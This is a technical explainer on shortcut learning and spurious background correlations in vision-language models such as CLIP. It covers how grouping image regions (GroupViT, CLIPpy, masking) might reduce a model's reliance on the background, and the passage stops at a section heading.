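# Spurious correlations and shortcut learning in vision-language models: does grouping image regions make them more robust?

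## The basic ideas behind shortcuts, zero-shot recognition and grouping

A vision-language model learns from images paired with text, and can then label a new photograph by comparing it with written descriptions. Such models often recognise an object partly by its surroundings. For example, a photograph might show a landbird, a bird of woods or fields, over open water. Given the descriptions "a photo of a landbird" and "a photo of a waterbird", a model may pick the second, because most pictures of birds over water in its training data show waterbirds. One proposed remedy is to train the model to group an image's pixels into objects and regions, in the hope that the label will then depend on the bird and not on the water.

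### Spurious correlations and shortcuts

A *spurious correlation* is a link between a label and a feature that goes with the label in the training data but doesn't define it. For example, water goes with the label "waterbird" in the training data, but it is not what makes a bird a waterbird. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) gives a formal definition. A task maps input features to a target, and whoever sets the task regards some of the inputs, $F_{\text{relevant}}$, as the proper basis for the answer. Any correlation between the target and an input outside $F_{\text{relevant}}$ is spurious, however strong it is. Whether a correlation is spurious therefore depends on the task. If the task is to sort photographs by habitat, water is a relevant feature, and any correlation between habitat and the shape of the bill is spurious.

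Some spurious correlations exist in the world, and others come from the way people collect data. If only the waterbird pictures in a collection carried a photographer's signature, the signature would predict the label too. Adding pictures from more photographers would weaken this correlation, but waterbirds would still usually appear near water because they live there.

A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious correlation and fails when the correlation breaks. An example is "if there is water, answer waterbird." Suppose a collection holds 1,000 landbirds and 1,000 waterbirds, and 95% of each kind appear against their usual background. *The Impact of Coreset Selection on Spurious Correlations and Group Robustness* (Dharmasiri, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives the same proportion for the training images of Waterbirds, a standard set of composite bird pictures. The paper measures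 the strength of the link between class $y$ and background $a$ by $P(a \mid y)/P(a)$, the background's frequency within the class divided by its frequency overall. In the example collection, the ratio for waterbirds and water is 0.95/0.5, or 1.9, where 1 would mean no link. If the collection is split at random into training and test parts, the water rule scores about 95% on the test part, but it is wrong about every landbird over water and every waterbird on land.

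This is why ordinary test accuracy does not reveal a shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when the shapes changed places, so it had learned location rather than shape. Both rules give the same answers on test images from the same source as the training data, and only images from a different source can show which rule the network learned. Geirhos and colleagues add in a footnote that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have taken this shortcut. Grouping may help in a similar way, by changing how a model is built or trained to block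 a shortcut that the data allow.

In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed with real photographs that a commercial image tagger recognised a cow in an alpine pasture with 99% confidence, but its top labels for a cow on a beach included "water" and "seashore" and not "cow". They then measured the effect of background using camera traps, which are triggered by an animal's heat or movement. Because the cameras are fixed, the background at each site hardly changes. A classifier trained on pictures from ten sites mislabelled 19.06% of new pictures from those sites and 41.04% of pictures from nine other sites.

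Beery and colleagues also tried cropping each animal out with a rectangular box and training on the crops. The error rate fell to 8.14% at familiar sites and 19.56% at new ones. Cropping halved the gap between familiar and new sites from 22 percentage points to 11, but the gap grew in relative terms. Error was 115% higher at new sites with full images and 140% higher with crops. Whether cropping made the classifier more robust therefore depends on whether the gap is measured in absolute or relative terms. The remaining gap does not isolate the effect of background, because the crops still include some scenery and the sites also differ in lighting and camera type.

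Newer and larger systems still have the problem. *Partition-Aware Unlearning for Removing Spurious Correlations in Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes how models that answer questions about images may respond to the background when the object is ambiguous or missing.

### How a dual encoder labels an image

Most research on grouping concerns a simpler design, the dual encoder. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known example, CLIP, which was trained on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP consists of two networks, an image encoder that turns a photograph into a vector, called its *embedding*, and a text encoder that turns a sentence into a vector of the same length.

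Training brings the vectors of matching images and captions together. Each step takes a batch of $N$ pairs (32,768 for CLIP) and compares every image with every caption. Write $x_i$ for the embedding of image $i$ and $y_i$ for that of its caption, both scaled to length one, so that their dot product is the cosine of the angle between them. The *contrastive loss* is then

$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(x_i^{\top}y_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(x_i^{\top}y_j/\tau)} \;-\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{\exp(y_i^{\top}x_i/\tau)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N}\exp(y_i^{\top}x_j/\tau)}$$

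The first term is small when each image is much more similar to its own caption than to the other captions in the batch. The second term is the same with images and captions swapped. The temperature $\tau$ controls how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. (Radford and colleagues halve the sum, which doesn't change where the minimum is.) The loss compares whole images with whole captions, and no part of it ties the word "bird" to the pixels of the bird.

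The trained model can label images from a new task with no further training, which is called *zero-shot classification*. The user writes one sentence per class, typically "a photo of a {label}", and the text encoder turns it into an embedding $t_c$. The prediction for an image with embedding $x$ is the class with the highest cosine similarity:

$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_{c}\ \cos(x, t_c)$$

The water can change the label by shifting the image embedding only slightly. Suppose the landbird over water has a similarity of 0.25 to the landbird sentence and 0.28 to the waterbird sentence (the numbers are invented). CLIP multiplies similarities by $1/\tau$, which is capped at 100, before it converts them into probabilities. At that cap, the difference of 0.03 gives "waterbird" a probability of 95%.

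Real CLIP embeddings show such a shift. *Density-Aware Translation of Spurious Correlations in Zero-Shot VLMs* (Hasanebrahimi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured how far the sentence "a photo of a waterbird" lies from different groups of bird images, relative to the spread of each group. On average, the sentence was closer to landbirds over water than to waterbirds on land. CLIP chooses labels by cosine similarity, not by this distance, but its accuracy is also consistent with a shift. The same model labelled 83.72% of the images correctly on average, but only 31.93% for the worst combination of bird and background.

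Grouping happens inside the image encoder, before it produces the single embedding. Many encoders are vision transformers, a design that Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues introduced in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020). A vision transformer cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into squares of $P \times P$ pixels, which gives $HW/P^2$ patches. For example, an image of 224 × 224 pixels with $P = 16$ gives 196 patches. The network turns each patch into a vector, adds a vector for its position, and passes the results through a stack of layers. In each layer, self-attention lets every patch use information from every other patch. The output vectors are called *patch tokens*. Each corresponds to one place in the image, though a token from the bird's wing may also carry information about the water.

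*Pooling* turns the patch tokens into one image embedding. Average pooling takes their mean. If the bird covers 30 of the 196 patches, the other 166 make up 85% of the terms in that mean. Maximum pooling takes the largest value of each vector component across all patches. The third option is to add a class token, an extra vector that doesn't correspond to any patch. It collects information from the patches through attention, and its final state serves as the embedding. Dosovitskiy and colleagues used a class token, and so do the vision-transformer versions of CLIP.

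### Grouping and zero-shot segmentation

*Perceptual grouping* means assigning the locations of an image to coherent regions. The idea goes back to Gestalt psychology. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (Ranasinghe, McKinzie and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two forms. Bottom-up grouping uses the image alone. An algorithm clusters patches with similar tokens, which splits the landbird photograph into a bird-shaped region and a water region, both unlabeled. Top-down grouping is guided by something outside the image, in this case language. Given the words "bird" and "water", it assigns each patch to one of them.

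With a dual encoder, top-down grouping needs no new machinery. It applies the zero-shot rule at every location instead of once per image. If $z_n$ is the token at patch $n$,

$$\hat{y}_n = \arg\max_{c}\ \cos(z_n, t_c)$$

The result is a map with a label for each patch, and producing this map without segmentation training is called *zero-shot segmentation*. The map depends on the list of candidate labels. If the list contains only "landbird" and "waterbird", patches of open water are given one of those two labels, so users often add a term such as "background".

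Zhou, Loy and Dai (2021), in *Extract Free Dense Labels from CLIP*, showed that CLIP can produce usable maps after a small change to its last attention layer. According to *CLIP-DINOiser* (2023), the change discards the queries and keys, which determine how much each location draws on the others, and keeps the values, which carry each location's content. The maps are noisy. Ranasinghe and colleagues got worse results when they compared tokens with labels in their own tests of CLIP. For one picture of a bird, CLIP labeled every location "bird", including the scenery. They trained a variant, CLIPpy, whose maps follow the outlines of objects much more closely.

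### Two measures of reliance on the background

A good map does not show what the label of the whole image rests on. Testing that takes images in which object and background vary separately. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, divide the images into groups, one for each combination of label $y$ and background $a$. Let $A(y,a)$ be the share of a group that the model labels correctly. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of these shares:

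$$\text{WGA} = \min_{y,a} A(y,a)$$

An image classifier that Sagawa and colleagues trained on Waterbirds in the standard way reached 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group.

Ranasinghe and colleagues use a different measure, the *domain gap*. For one class, it is the accuracy lost when the usual background gives way to the unusual one:

$$\Delta_y = A(y, a_{\text{usual}}) - A(y, a_{\text{unusual}})$$

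They chose it over worst-case accuracy because they wanted to isolate how far the background sways the prediction. The two measures can rank models in opposite orders, as these invented accuracies for two models show:

| | Landbird on land | Landbird over water | Waterbird on water | Waterbird on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 95% | 65% | 92% | 74% |
| Model B | 62% | 60% | 61% | 58% |

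Model A is more accurate than Model B in all four cells, and its worst-group accuracy is 65%, compared with 58% for Model B. But Model A has domain gaps of 30 points for landbirds (95 − 65) and 18 for waterbirds (92 − 74), while Model B's are only 2 and 3 points, so the gaps alone make Model B look far more robust. The background barely affects Model B's predictions because the bird has little effect on them either. A model that answered "landbird" for every image would have a gap of zero for both classes and a worst-group accuracy of zero.

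High worst-group accuracy guarantees a small gap. If the worst group's accuracy is 90%, every other group's lies between 90% and 100%, so no gap can exceed 10 points. But a small gap can occur at any level of accuracy, so a domain gap needs to be reported with the underlying accuracies.

Published results contain the same pattern. Hasanebrahimi and colleagues tested CLIP on a set of satellite images with 62 classes. When they added group information to the text descriptions, the gap shrank from 7.96 to 5.94 points, but average accuracy fell from 26.02% to 14.69% and worst-group accuracy from 18.06% to 8.75%. (Their "gap" is average accuracy minus worst-group accuracy, a different quantity from the domain gap, though it misleads in the same way.)

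Average accuracy cannot replace either measure. Model A would score about 92% on a test set with equal numbers of both birds and 95% of each against its usual background, and that score would not reveal its trouble with landbirds over water. *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) reports a rank correlation of only 0.27, across 194 released models, between accuracy on ImageNet, the standard recognition benchmark, and worst-group accuracy on car images with two misleading cues.

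Ranasinghe and colleagues reported that CLIPpy produced better segmentation maps than CLIP and had a smaller domain gap on Waterbirds, and they attributed the smaller gap to the better maps. A model that can locate an object may plausibly rely less on its surroundings, but this does not necessarily follow. The map comes from the separate patch tokens and the label from the pooled embedding, so a model could outline a landbird correctly and still label the photograph a waterbird.

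## How background enters an image embedding and what grouping could change

A model may label a landbird as a waterbird because there is water behind it. Whether grouping can prevent this depends on how the water affects the label. Contrastive training rewards the encoder for representing water, and attention then spreads this information into the bird's tokens.

### Why contrastive training keeps the scenery

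Any feature in the image embedding that helps pick the right caption out of the batch lowers the contrastive loss. Suppose 328 (an invented number) of the 32,768 captions in a CLIP batch describe water scenes. A model that guesses at random has an image-to-caption loss of ln 32,768, or about 10.4. A model that recognises only water can rule out all but 328 captions for a water picture, so its loss on that picture is ln 328, or about 5.8. Recognising the bird would lower the loss further, but the loss does not penalise using the water.

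If most pictures captioned "a photo of a landbird" show land, training can move the caption's embedding towards land backgrounds, even though the caption doesn't mention them. *SAGE* (2025) models the unmentioned "land background" as a hidden feature of the text.

*Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2023) proves that contrastive training can recover the factors that images and captions share and separate them from factors found in only one of the two. This would remove a camera's sensor noise, for example, which no caption describes, but not water when captions mention it. The theorem also guarantees only that the shared factors are recovered as a block, in which bird and water may be mixed together.

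Chen, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Causal Marriage between VLM and IRM from Understanding to Reasoning*, extend this kind of result to single words and phrases, and ask when the environment would not affect CLIP's predictions. They assume optimal encoders, infinitely many training pairs, and shared factors that split into a class part and an environment part. They also assume that the context words of a prompt depend on the environment part but not the class part. If no such split exists, every recovered feature carries some information about the environment. Even with the split, they add another training objective for the proof, using captions with the environment words removed.

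A low loss does not guarantee that the encoder represents the bird well. According to *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021), an encoder that could use several predictive features may represent only some of them. It often keeps simpler features, such as colour, and leaves out shape.

### When the object outweighs the background

CLIP nevertheless copes with unfamiliar images better than many classifiers trained on labels. Xue, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) explain why with a theoretical model in *Understanding the Robustness of Multi-modal Contrastive Learning to Distribution Shift*. *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs* (2024) uses almost the same model to prove that CLIP can fail badly when the background changes.

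In both analyses, images and captions have the same two features, one for the object and one for the background. Let $y$ be $+1$ for a landbird and $-1$ for a waterbird, and let $a$ be $+1$ for land and $-1$ for water. The object feature $z_{\text{obj}}$ is normally distributed with mean $y$ and variance $\sigma^2$. The background feature $z_{\text{bg}}$ has mean $\mu a$ and a smaller variance, so $\mu$ is the strength of the background. In training, $a = y$ with probability $p$ close to 1. Each encoder is a single matrix, the loss is a linear approximation of CLIP's, and the number of input dimensions grows at least as fast as the number of training pairs.

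Xue and colleagues show that the similarity between an image and a text is then approximately a weighted sum of products of their features. The weight on each product is the covariance of the two features across the training pairs. A class description contains the object feature and no background, so the model answers "landbird" when

$$(1+\sigma^2)\,z_{\text{obj}} + \mu(2p-1)\,z_{\text{bg}} > 0$$

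The background has a weight here, even though the description doesn't mention it, because landbirds and land occurred together in training. The object's weight grows with $\sigma^2$. Training contrasts each picture with the captions of other pictures of the same class, which Xue and colleagues call *intra-class contrasting*. This encourages the model to learn how one landbird differs from another. Ordinary training on labels does not encourage this, and it favours the feature that varies least, which is the background.

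Xue and colleagues set $\mu = 1$ and assume $\sigma \geq 1$. *A Sober Look* assumes a strong background, with $\mu \geq (\sigma^2+2)/2$, which is 1.5 when $\sigma = 1$. The table applies the formula to both cases, with $\sigma = 1$, an almost perfect correlation, and negligible variance in the background feature. The last row sets $z_{\text{bg}}$ to zero after training, as an ideal grouping step would.

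| Background | Accuracy, usual background | Accuracy, unusual background |
|---|---|---|
| Strength 1 | 93% | 69% |
| Strength 1.5 | 98% | 45% |
| Removed at test time | 84% | 84% |

At strength 1, the model does much better on unusual backgrounds than a classifier trained on labels, whose accuracy there is at most one third under the same assumptions, but the model still has a domain gap of 24 points. At strength 1.5, it does worse than guessing on unusual backgrounds. The two theorems are compatible because they assume different background strengths. *A Sober Look* interprets a strong background as one that fills much of the image, as open water does behind a small bird.

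Removing the background closes the gap but lowers accuracy on images with usual backgrounds from 93% or 98% to 84%. The background helps this model classify images as long as the correlation holds, so a grouping method that works should lose some accuracy on ordinary test images.

The favourable result also depends on what the captions describe. If they name only the class and don't describe the individual bird's appearance, the object's weight falls from $1+\sigma^2$ to 1. With $\mu = 1$, accuracy on unusual backgrounds then drops from 69% to 50%. Describing variation in the water has almost no effect.

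Captions can also help by mentioning a feature when it appears in pictures of other classes. Most pictures of trees show green leaves, but a picture of a wolf may have bare trees behind it. If its caption mentions the trees, training can separate "tree" from "green". Xue and colleagues prove that this effect has a sharp threshold in a second model, which has many classes and no noise. Suppose there are 202 classes, the spurious feature is twice as strong as the true one, and features appear at half strength in pictures of other classes. By their formula, accuracy is 100% if captions mention each feature outside the image's own class more than 44% of the time, and at most 50% if they mention it less often.

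Xue and colleagues used handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds to test the role of captions. In training, 99.5% of the digits 0 to 4 were on blue and 99.5% of the digits 5 to 9 were on red. The test backgrounds were random. Contrastive training did better than training on labels, but only when the simulated captions were specific enough about the digit. In experiments with real captions, replacing the captions with bare class labels made the models less robust on shifted versions of ImageNet.

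The test in *A Sober Look* used nine object classes, each linked to one background colour in 80% of the training images. The captions named either the object alone or both the object and the colour. With both kinds of caption, fine-tuning CLIP on the contrastive loss gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary supervised fine-tuning. This fits the analysis by Xue and colleagues, since neither kind of caption describes the individual object. *A Sober Look* also reports that released CLIP models lose accuracy on CounterAnimal, a collection of real photographs of animals in unusual surroundings.

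### Object and background nearly add up

These theorems treat the embedding as a linear function of object and background. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, measured how close real encoders come to this. They pasted random objects from MS-COCO, a set of everyday photographs with object outlines, onto random scenes from the Places365 collection, which gave 300,000 composites. For each one they computed the embeddings $v_a$ of the object alone, $v_b$ of the background alone and $v_{a,b}$ of the composite, all scaled to length one. The additivity score is the cosine similarity between the composite's embedding and the sum of the other two:

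$$S = \frac{v_{a,b}\cdot(v_a+v_b)}{\lVert v_{a,b}\rVert\,\lVert v_a+v_b\rVert}$$

A score of 1 means that the composite's embedding points in the same direction as the sum. Among encoders of the same size (ViT-B/16), CLIP scored 0.82 on average, and SigLIP 2, a newer dual encoder trained with a different contrastive loss, scored 0.91. DINOv2, which learns from images without captions or labels, scored 0.66. Two encoders trained on ImageNet labels scored 0.72 and 0.75.

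If the sum is a good approximation, the background contributes its own term to every zero-shot score. Let $t_L$ and $t_W$ be the embeddings of the landbird and waterbird descriptions. Then, for some positive constant $k$,

$$v_{a,b}\cdot(t_L-t_W) \approx k\,\big[\,v_a\cdot(t_L-t_W) + v_b\cdot(t_L-t_W)\,\big]$$

The model predicts "landbird" when the bracket is positive. Water makes the second term negative, and the model mislabels a landbird when that term outweighs the bird's. This can happen even if the water doesn't obscure the bird or change how the encoder represents it.

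The high scores alone are weak evidence for Zaazou and Thomas's conclusion that the background remains strongly encoded. An encoder that ignored backgrounds completely would have $v_{a,b} = v_a$. If its object and background embeddings had a cosine similarity of $\rho$, it would score $\sqrt{(1+\rho)/2}$, which is 0.71 for $\rho = 0$ and 0.91, the same as SigLIP 2, for $\rho = 0.65$. High values of $\rho$ are plausible because, as Zaazou and Thomas note, natural images occupy only a narrow cone of the embedding space, and the score does not correct for this. DINOv2's lower score does not mean that it ignores backgrounds either, since an encoder that did would score at least 0.71 unless $\rho$ were negative.

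Another of their measurements is more persuasive. They averaged the embeddings of one object over more and more random backgrounds. The average moved closer to the text naming the object and further from texts naming backgrounds. If single composites had contained no background information, averaging would have had none to remove. (The same averages supply the targets for a method of retraining the encoder.)

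### Three conditions for grouping to help

Grouping works on patches, so the sum has to be broken down further. Define the margin of a patch with token $z_n$ as $m_n = z_n\cdot(t_L-t_W)$, which is positive if the patch favours "landbird". With average pooling, the label of the whole image depends on the sign of the average margin. If a grouping step restricts the average to a region $R$, the margin becomes

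$$m_R = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{n\in R}(o_n+\ell_n)$$

where $o_n$ comes from what the patch itself shows and $\ell_n$ from information about its surroundings. (The formula is exact only for average pooling. A class token weights the patches unequally, and maximum pooling is not a sum at all.)

Three things must hold for the landbird over water to get the right label. The grouping must separate the bird from most of the water, so that few patches in $R$ have a negative $o_n$. The bird's tokens must contain little context leakage, meaning that $\ell_n$ does not cancel $o_n$. And region selection must pick the bird as $R$, because even a perfect outline of the bird doesn't help if the label is based on a neighboring region.

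An invented example illustrates each condition. An image has 16 patches, of which four show the bird and favour "landbird" by 0.10 each, and twelve show water and favour "waterbird" by 0.04 each.

| Patches averaged | Average margin | Label |
|---|---|---|
| All 16, no grouping | (4 × 0.10 − 12 × 0.04) / 16 = −0.005 | waterbird (wrong) |
| The 4 bird patches | 0.10 | landbird (right) |
| The 4 bird patches, each shifted 0.12 towards "waterbird" by leakage | 0.10 − 0.12 = −0.02 | waterbird (wrong) |
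| The 12 water patches | −0.04 | waterbird (wrong) |

Each bird patch is much stronger evidence than each water patch, and the water outweighs the bird in the overall average only because it covers three times the area. Even a rough separation can therefore work, since a region with all four bird patches and nine water patches still has a positive total, 0.40 − 0.36 = 0.04. There is less room for leakage, because any shift above 0.10 changes the label even if the mask is perfect.

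Region selection is difficult because the obvious method can bring the shortcut back. Suppose the model uses whichever region favours one class description over the other by the largest margin. In the example this is the bird, with a margin of 0.10 against 0.04 for the water. But if the bird were blurred and its patches favoured "landbird" by only 0.03, the model would use the water and answer "waterbird".

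In *Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2025) trained a model to find the relevant parts of an image from class labels alone, using pictures in which cats were mostly indoors and dogs mostly outdoors. One of the eight "parts" it found was indoor scenery. When they excluded that part, worst-group accuracy rose from 78.8% to 81.7%.

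### How attention carries the water into the bird's tokens

Leakage comes from self-attention. Leaving out normalisation and some other components, one layer updates the token of patch $n$ as

$$z_n^{\text{new}} = z_n + \sum_m \alpha_{nm} V z_m$$

where $V$ is a learned matrix and the attention weights $\alpha_{nm}$ add up to 1 over all patches $m$. If a bird patch in the example attended equally to all 16 patches, three quarters of the weight in this sum would be on water. The next layer mixes tokens that are already mixed. A mask applied to the final tokens, known as *late masking*, deletes the water patches but cannot take out what the bird patches have absorbed from them.

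*Early masking* hides the background before any mixing, for example by blanking out its pixels. The 2025 model of Aniraj and colleagues instead blocks attention in every layer of its classifying stage. It adds $-\infty$ to the attention score between two patches if either lies outside the mask, which makes their attention weight zero.

Comparing early and late masking can show how much leakage matters. In *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023) trained classifiers to distinguish 200 bird species and tested them on birds of the same species pasted onto new backgrounds. They kept the pretrained encoders fixed and trained only the final layer. With a vision transformer, accuracy was 76.55% both without a mask and with late masking, and 86.93% with early masking.

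Late masking did help with a convolutional network, whose features stay closer to their place in the image. It raised accuracy from 65.96% to 77.95%, close to the 80.10% from early masking. This contrast is consistent with attention causing the leakage. When the researchers trained the whole transformer instead, late masking improved on no masking (74.76% against 68.36%), but early masking reached 88.81%.

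The 2025 paper makes a similar comparison on the two-class Waterbirds task, using correct outlines of the birds. Worst-group accuracy was 84.0% with late masking and 97.2% with early masking. None of these models was a zero-shot CLIP classifier, so the figures do not measure how much leakage lowers CLIP's accuracy.

CLIP appears to mix object and context too. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *CorrCLIPv2*, restrict attention in CLIP's last layer to patches within the same object, which improves segmentation. They point out that this can't undo the mixing in earlier layers, so the embedding of a cat in a dark cage may still be close to that of "fence".

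Information also moves from the object into the background. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) proposes that large vision transformers learn to store information about the whole image in the tokens of redundant patches. Shi, Yu and Yang (2026), in *Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, checked whether the patch token most similar to the class token lay inside a box drawn around the object. In OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP, it was inside the box for 39.8% of images with a vision transformer and 53.9% with a convolutional network. In a transformer trained on ImageNet labels, hiding the half of the patches most similar to the class token barely affected accuracy, so their tokens had probably picked up the object's identity from elsewhere. A token over open water may therefore match the word "bird", and discarding it may discard information about the bird.

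Limiting attention reduces this spread but also lowers accuracy. When Shi and colleagues restricted attention to local windows in every layer of a small transformer, the share of images whose best-matching patch was inside the box rose from 50.1% to 59.8%, but ImageNet accuracy fell from 72.3% to 63.9%.

Less mixing between patches can also make a model less robust. Ghosal, Ming and Li (2022), in *Are Vision Transformers Robust to Spurious Correlations?*, fine-tuned image classifiers on Waterbirds and found that restricting attention to nearby patches sharply reduced robustness. With global attention, patches all over the image attended most to distinctive details of the bird, such as its beak and claws. When pretrained on ImageNet-21k, their best transformer reached a worst-group accuracy of 89.3%, compared with 80.5% for the best convolutional network. With the smaller ImageNet-1k, the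 best transformer reached only 46.7%, compared with 64.9% for the best convolutional network. Global attention can thus bring in evidence about the bird or about the water, depending on what the model has learned to attend to.

Theory alone cannot show which effect is larger in a given model. The encoders in the theorems are single matrices without patches or attention, so leakage and region selection cannot occur in them. The background strength $\mu$, which determines whether the result is favourable, is assumed, not measured. Training a model to group also changes the tokens, so CLIPpy may have more or less leakage than CLIP.

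## How vision-language models are trained to group image regions

GroupViT and CLIPpy, both from 2022, learn to group image regions from captions, which may mention a bird and a lake but don't give the location of either. GroupViT has a grouping step inside the network, while CLIPpy keeps the standard vision transformer but changes its pooling and starting weights. Newer encoders add training losses for individual patches.

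### GroupViT: merging patches inside the network

In *GroupViT*, Xu, De Mello and colleagues (2022) modified a small vision transformer so that it merges the 196 patches of an image into 8 segments. It does this with *group tokens*, extra vectors that the model learns in training and uses for every image. In the trained model, some group tokens attended mostly to one kind of content, such as eyes or grass.

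1. The network adds 64 group tokens to the patch tokens, and six transformer layers mix information among all of them.
2. A grouping block assigns each patch to one group token and merges the patches that share a group, which leaves up to 64 segments.
3. The network adds 8 new group tokens. After three more layers, a second grouping block merges the segments into 8.
4. The last three layers process the 8 segments, and their average, after a small further network, is the image embedding.

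To assign patch $j$ with token $p_j$, the grouping block scores it against every group token $g_i$:

$$A_{ij} = \frac{\exp(W_q g_i\cdot W_k p_j + \gamma_i)}{\sum_k \exp(W_q g_k\cdot W_k p_j + \gamma_k)}$$

$W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned matrices and $\gamma_i$ is random noise. The patch goes entirely to the group with the highest score, which Xu and colleagues call *hard assignment*. If $S_i$ is the set of patches in group $i$, the token of the new segment is

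$$s_i = g_i + W_o\,\frac{1}{|S_i|}\sum_{j\in S_i} W_v p_j$$

where $W_o$ and $W_v$ are also learned. Picking the highest score has no useful gradient, so training computes the output from the hard choice and the gradient from the scores $A_{ij}$.

Xu and colleagues trained their model on 26 million image-caption pairs, with no masks. Besides the usual contrastive loss, they used a second one, for which they picked three nouns from each caption, turned each into a sentence such as "a photo of a dog", and treated all three sentences as matches for the image.

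To segment an image, the model compares each of the 8 segments with the class names. The standard score is *mean intersection over union* (mIoU), which is the overlap of the predicted and true regions divided by their union, averaged over classes. GroupViT scored 52.3% on PASCAL VOC, a set of photographs with 20 object classes and a background class. Xu and colleagues also trained an ordinary vision transformer with CLIP's loss and clustered its output tokens, which scored 25.0% at best.

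Much of this came from hard assignment, which puts each patch in only one group. In a smaller version with one grouping stage, mIoU was 39.3% with hard assignment and 25.1% with soft assignment, where every patch contributed a little to every group. Xu and colleagues suspect that soft groups are difficult to name because they all contain information from the same patches.

However, hard assignment doesn't prevent context leakage, because six layers of attention have already mixed information across the patches before the first grouping block separates them. Late masking has a similar problem.

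GroupViT also has no region selection, since the image embedding averages all the segments. What changes is the weight of each region. In the earlier invented example, four bird patches favoured "landbird" by 0.10 each and twelve water patches favoured "waterbird" by 0.04 each, and the overall average gave the wrong label. If the bird and the water each form one segment, the average becomes (0.10 − 0.04) / 2 = 0.03 and the label is right, because the water's larger area no longer matters. But if the water is split into three segments, the average is (0.10 − 3 × 0.04) / 4 = −0.005, and the label is wrong again. (This ignores the layers after the merging.)

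GroupViT's zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet was 42.9%, compared with 42.4% for an ordinary transformer trained on captions. This result is not evidence that GroupViT ignores backgrounds, since ignoring them should lower accuracy on ordinary photographs.

Many of GroupViT's errors come from misnaming segments rather than drawing them badly. When Xu and colleagues gave each segment the class name that best fitted the true masks, mIoU rose from 52.3% to 73.7% on VOC and from 22.4% to 54.6% on PASCAL Context, which also labels scenery. The model usually put ground, road or wall into a single segment but often misnamed it, perhaps because captions seldom mention such things.

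### CLIPpy: new pooling and new starting weights

Ranasinghe and colleagues wanted grouping without a special architecture. CLIPpy uses the same size of vision transformer as their CLIP baseline (ViT-B/16) and the same contrastive loss, with four changes:

- **Image encoder.** Training starts from the weights of DINO, a model that learned from ImageNet pictures without labels. DINO trains a "student" network to give a crop of an image the same representation that a "teacher" network gives the whole image. The teacher is a running average of earlier students. Ranasinghe and colleagues chose DINO because its features were already good at locating objects.
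- **Text encoder.** Training starts from Sentence-T5, a language model already trained to produce one vector per sentence.
- **Pooling.** Maximum pooling replaces the class token.
- **Token sub-sampling.** Training uses images at up to twice the usual resolution but drops 80% of the patches at random. This prepares the model to segment images at higher resolution at little extra cost.

Most of the models were trained on CC-12M, a public set of 12 million image-caption pairs. On VOC, CLIPpy reached an mIoU of 50.8%, compared with 17.5% for a CLIP model that Ranasinghe and colleagues trained on the same data. On COCO with 133 classes, many of them scenery, CLIPpy scored 23.8% and the CLIP model 7.8%. Training CLIPpy on a private set of 134 million image-caption pairs improved recognition far more than grouping, raising its ImageNet accuracy from 45.3% to 60.3% but its VOC score only from 50.8%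 to 52.2%.

### The argument for maximum pooling

Ranasinghe and colleagues explain the effect of maximum pooling by the gradients. If $z_{n,d}$ is component $d$, or *channel* $d$, of the token at patch $n$, the pooled embedding is $x_d = \max_n z_{n,d}$. The gradient of the loss $L$ is then

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{n,d}} = \begin{cases}\partial L/\partial x_d & \text{if patch } n \text{ has the largest value in channel } d\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

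With average pooling over $N$ patches, every patch would receive $\frac{1}{N}\,\partial L/\partial x_d$ instead. Suppose many captions mention a dog, and the dog is in a different place in each picture. With max pooling, each update can change only the patches that supply the maximum values, and the pooled result has to match the caption. Ranasinghe and colleagues propose that the easiest solution is for the dog's own patches to supply those values, so only those patches learn to match the word "dog".

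This hypothesis about training has some gaps. Maximum pooling takes the maximum separately for each channel, so the values in different channels can come from different patches. Suppose one channel responds to birds and another to water. A bird patch has the values 0.9 and 0.1, and a water patch has 0.2 and 0.8. With four bird patches and twelve water patches, average pooling gives 0.375 for the bird channel and 0.625 for the water channel, while maximum pooling gives 0.9 and 0.8. Maximum pooling helps a small bird by removing the advantage that water gets from its larger area, but the embedding would still contain the water's full value even if there were only one water patch.

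Captions also name scenery. If a caption reads "a duck on a lake", the lake counts toward the match as much as the duck does, so by the same argument, training should teach the model to match lake patches to "lake". CLIPpy's higher score on COCO's scenery classes fits this prediction. But training a model to represent both the duck and the lake well does not train it to leave the lake out of the image embedding.

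Maximum pooling also does not rule out the behaviour of CLIP, which labelled every location in one picture "bird". If all patches have the same token, their maximum equals their average, so both kinds of pooling give the same loss. Any difference between their results must come from where training starts and the path it takes.

A more direct way to concentrate the gradient is to weight whole patches by their similarity to the caption. Ranasinghe and colleagues tried this in short runs without pretrained weights. The sharpest weighting, which is closest to selecting one patch, failed to train and scored 0% on ImageNet. The smoothest reached 15.8% mIoU on VOC, compared with 37.4% for maximum pooling. Concentrating the gradient is therefore not enough on its own, though a failed run is weak evidence about the mechanism.

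### Which of CLIPpy's changes matter

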